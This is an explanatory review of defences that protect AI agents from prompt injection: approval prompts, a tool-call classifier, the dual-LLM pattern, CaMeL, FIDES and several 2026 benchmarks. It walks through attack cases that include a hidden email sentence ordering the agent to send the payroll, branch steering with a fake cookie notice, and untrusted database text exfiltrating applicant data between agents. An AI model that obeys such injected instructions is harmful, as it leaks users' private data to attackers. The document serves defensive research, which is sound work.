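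Products also let users reduce the number of prompts. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI let users approve a single action or give permission for a session or longer. The longer permissions can undo the protection. If the user clicks "always allow" for the purchase order and this covers all outgoing mail, the payroll email will go out without a prompt. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either turned prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. To follow MITRE's rule, the gate would have to suspend these permissions once the context became tainted.

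Since August 2026, Claude Code's individual and team plans have by default replaced most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that judges each tool call. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to its testers. A separate test used attacks designed to defeat the classifier, including some by the safety company Apollo Research that Anthropic had not seen. After improvements, the classifier missed 7 per cent of these attacks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

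If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent cannot make progress, Claude Code returns to manual approval. A run of blocked calls can be a sign of an attack, so the user may have to start approving calls when a wrong approval would do the most damage.

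## Keeping untrusted content away from the model that chooses actions

Blocking tool calls and asking for approval both apply when the model that chooses actions has already read untrusted content. If a separate model reads that content instead, the agent can keep acting after a hostile email arrives.

### The dual-LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A planner model takes the user's request and chooses tool calls, but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, connects the two. It runs the tools, stores each untrusted result in a variable, and gives the planner only the variable's name.

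In the supplier example, the planner issues a call to fetch the supplier's latest email, and the controller stores the email as `$VAR1`. The planner then has the quarantined model search `$VAR1` for the address where the purchase order should go, and the controller stores the answer as `$VAR2`. Finally, the planner issues a call to send the purchase order to `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the real address when it runs the call. The hidden sentence about the payroll reaches only the quarantined model, which can't open or send anything.

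The controller can pass an answer back to the planner if the answer cannot contain an instruction. For example, the quarantined model might sort an email into one of five categories, and the controller would check that the output is exactly one of the five.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. The quarantined model can still write text for the user, such as a summary with instructions to paste private data into an attacker's website.

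An attacker can also misuse a call that the planner has already chosen. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw, and Willison acknowledged it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). The hidden sentence could tell the quarantined model to answer with the attacker's address, and the planner would send the purchase order to `$VAR2` without access to the address stored there. The attacker would receive the order but not the payroll, because the planner chose the attachment.

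### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, to check the values in each call as well as separate the two models. The planner begins by turning the user's request into a short program, before any tool runs. For the supplier example, it might write:

```
email   = get_latest_email(sender="supplier")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the address for purchase orders",
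                                email, EmailAddress)
order   = get_file("purchase order")
send_email(to=address, attachment=order)
```

The program uses a restricted version of Python, without features such as open-ended loops. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The interpreter gives every value a label that records where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Derived values inherit labels here too, so `address` has the supplier's email as a source.

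Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that takes the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call. Suppose the policy for sending mail requires the recipient to be a permitted reader of the attachment, and the purchase order's permitted readers are the user and the supplier's usual address. The order is sent if the email gives that address. But if the hidden sentence has led the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, the policy refuses the call or prompts the user. The email also cannot cause the program to open the payroll, because no line of the program does that and the email cannot add lines to it.

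The policy would also stop the order if the supplier really had changed its address, so the user would still have to check some honest requests. But because each value has its own label, reading the email can restrict only calls that use its contents, whereas the simple gate would restrict other calls too.

The division can also protect the user's privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the planner would then see the user's request but not the email.

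CaMeL checks a call only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before any tool runs. Their software tests the paths the program could take against rules, such as never sending a direct message to an untrusted recipient. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives a description of that path and can rewrite the program. This feedback is safe because the agent has not yet read anything untrusted. The check may reject some safe programs because it treats loops cautiously, and it can't replace checks that depend on actual values, such as the address in the email.

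### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested their gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark that places the attacker's text where an outsider's text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), fixed code rather than a language model then judges the outcome by inspecting the simulated accounts, for example to see whether the agent sent an email or transferred money.

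Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. The loss was much smaller than the one the simple gate caused in the office, banking and Slack environments, although the two tests may have used different models.

CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compared several defences on AgentDojo by counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task, the highest token use of any defence in the comparison. Someone also has to write and update the policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, doubts that ordinary users can do this well.

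### FIDES

In FIDES, Costa and colleagues' own planner, a model chooses one tool call at a time instead of writing a whole program in advance. It receives each result with the untrusted parts replaced by variable names. After a call that reads the supplier's email, the model might receive the sender's authenticated address but only `#read_emails_0.body` in place of the message. The software hides only data that would change the context's label, so the context stays trusted and the model can still use the rest.

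When a later call uses a variable, the software fills in the hidden content along with its label. The gate can then check the choice of tool and each argument separately. For example, it could require a trusted recipient but allow the message text to come from an untrusted web page.

Sometimes the planner needs information from hidden data before it can choose a call. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks the agent to create a calendar event if any of three emails requests a meeting. The planner has the quarantined model answer yes or no, and reads only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable, and the planner passes that variable to the calendar without reading it. An attacker could make the answer wrong but could not fit an instruction into it. The planner may also open a variable in full, which taints the context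 and triggers the usual restrictions.

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with the simple gate and with a stricter design in which the planner cannot open variables or query the quarantined model. The table shows task completion with GPT-4o without attacks. No attack broke the policies in any of the three designs.

| Environment | Simple gate | Variables only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 37.0% | 48.0% | 59.0% |
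| Travel | 73.0% | 44.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 37.5% | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 20.0% | 35.2% | 47.6% |

On average, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the simple gate. It did worse in travel, where the simple gate blocks little that the tasks need and GPT-4o sometimes mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's completion rate in travel rose from 41 to 68 per cent, and its average advantage over the simple gate rose to 16 points. The tests left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, which most of the tasks did not need.

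FIDES hides data in variables, but it still needs policies. Without them, 21 attacks succeeded because the planner could open a variable and follow the instructions inside. The variables-only design stopped every attack even without policies. Many of FIDES's remaining failures were in banking tasks that required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

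### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) includes these designs in a wider set of patterns. The patterns share a principle, close to MITRE's rule, that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern limits what an agent can do.

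| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing the model chooses |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of calls before reading anything untrusted | The contents of a planned call, such as an email's text |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer for that document |
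| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted values only as variables | The values in the variables |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a program that handles the untrusted values | The values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The call the model chose from that prompt |

CaMeL is a code-then-execute design. FIDES takes its variables from the dual-LLM pattern, but lets the planner see trusted results and revise its next step. Context minimisation instead addresses hostile text in the user's prompt, such as text pasted from a website.

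### Tasks that the planner cannot foresee

A program can handle only the events that the planner wrote branches for. An online shop might unexpectedly ask the agent to log in before checkout, or the supplier might say that it now takes orders only through a web form. Following such a request is part of the user's task, even though the request comes from untrusted text.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that AgentDojo hides this weakness because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan. Costa and colleagues classed many more of the tasks as data-dependent, including over 40 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks. But they counted every task in which no single sequence of calls and final answer works for all data, and a program can handle some of those with a branch.

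Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks, with 560 attack cases. Every task requires the agent to plan as it works and includes a helpful instruction from a third party. The tasks average 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Agents using CaMeL or either of two other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent.

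According to *AutoDojo* (2026), Li and colleagues recorded zero task completion for CaMeL with every model they tested. The attack success rate was also zero, but that is weak evidence for the defence when the agent completes no tasks. It is unclear how much of the failure comes from the fixed plan. CaMeL also needs policies written for each set of tools, so *AutoDojo* omits it from its own AgentDyn tests.

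Li and colleagues respond with a harder benchmark and do not propose a new defence. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to revise a plan safely. A planner assigns steps to several agents, any of which may be malicious. When a step fails, the agent chooses a reason from a fixed list, and the planner never sees the agent's own words. The planner can then repair the unfinished part of the plan using a fixed set of operations, and the new plan must satisfy the original policies.

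Kaer blocked 92.3 per cent of attacks with one version of GPT-5.6 and 88.0 per cent with another, and completed 64.3 and 65.7 per cent of ordinary tasks. ControlValve, an earlier defence, blocked 69.8 and 80.4 per cent of attacks and completed 54.3 and 34.3 per cent of tasks. In most of the attacks that got past Kaer, an agent reported success but returned false output. When Mallick and colleagues added a language model to check the outputs, the proportion of attacks blocked rose from about 87 to 96.8 per cent with both models. Kaer helps when a planned step fails for a known reason, but its fixed list of reasons can't describe an unfamiliar form or an unexpected instruction.

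### Using a computer without seeing the screen

This difficulty is greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before every action. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write the entire plan before it saw anything on the screen. The plan includes many checks, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. A quarantined model looks at the screen to answer each check, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

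These plans averaged 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 tool calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan consisted of alternatives that the agent did not use in a given run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, the design kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. It improved some smaller open models by up to 19 per cent, perhaps because the detailed plans made up for those models' weaker planning.

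An attacker cannot add a step to the plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and the agent clicked it as part of its normal routine, which took it to the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply to clicks, because a click at a given point on the screen could close a notice or delete a file.

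Foerster and colleagues propose comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and having a second model check the first model's reading of the screenshot. Neither check is guaranteed to work. An attacker who controls an advertisement can also write its code, and the researchers altered an image's pixels so that the quarantined model gave a plausible but wrong answer.

### Agents that give each other instructions

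Protecting each agent with CaMeL does not necessarily protect a group of them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL-protected agents: one that coordinated the work, one that read a database and one that sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. An attacker had put text in the database with instructions to send the data to an outside email address as well.

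The database agent and the coordinator both kept the text away from their planners. But the coordinator put its summary into a sentence asking the messaging agent to send it to Julie, and the untrusted text lost its label when it passed between the agents. The messaging agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planner read the attacker's instruction and added an email to the outside address.

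To fix the flaw, Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data through separate channels. The receiving planner reads only the instruction, and the data arrives as a variable with its label. In tests on an extended version of AgentDojo with five models, the attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. The flaw matters despite the small difference between the last two figures, because an attacker who knows how the agents communicate can target it. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest with the strongest models. The researchers ran these tests without CaMeL's policies, which might have stopped the email to the outside address.

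### What a refused call can reveal

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves what can leak when an attacker controls how the model responds to injected text, whereas benchmarks test a defence against particular attacks. Dongol checked the proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The definition of security compares an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and the same gate but never obeys untrusted content. The real agent is secure if it reveals only secrets that the imaginary one could also reveal. Under this definition, an assistant may send its user's calendar to people who request a meeting, if that is its job, but it is not secure if an injection can make it send a password reset code too.

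One of the theorems supports a strict form of MITRE's rule. The agent is secure in this sense if the gate permanently withdraws, as soon as untrusted content arrives, every tool that an injection could call. The theorem applies to agents with a fixed plan and to injections that each cause a single call. It assumes the attacker sees only the calls that go through, not their timing or any refusals, and it does not cover attacks that cause harm without leaking data.

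Dongol also examined dual-LLM agents. Suppose the quarantined model reads the user's private notes and an attacker's email, and the plan is to send its answer back to the attacker. Without labels, an injection in the email can make the model copy the notes into the answer. With CaMeL-style labels, the gate blocks anything derived from the notes, whatever the quarantined model does, but it also blocks a legitimate reply.

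Labels on the data can miss leaks if the plan has branches. A program might send the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Neither number is private, so both pass the check, but the choice between them can reveal a fact from the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values according to the conditions that led to them. It is meant to prevent this leak, but Dongol has not yet analysed it.

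Even a correct refusal can leak data. If the injection puts the notes into an outgoing message, the gate will block the message, but an error report or public log that includes the blocked call would still reveal the notes. Dongol therefore advises keeping the arguments of refused calls out of anything an attacker can see. A user asked to approve a call still needs to see its arguments, so the software should show them only to that user.
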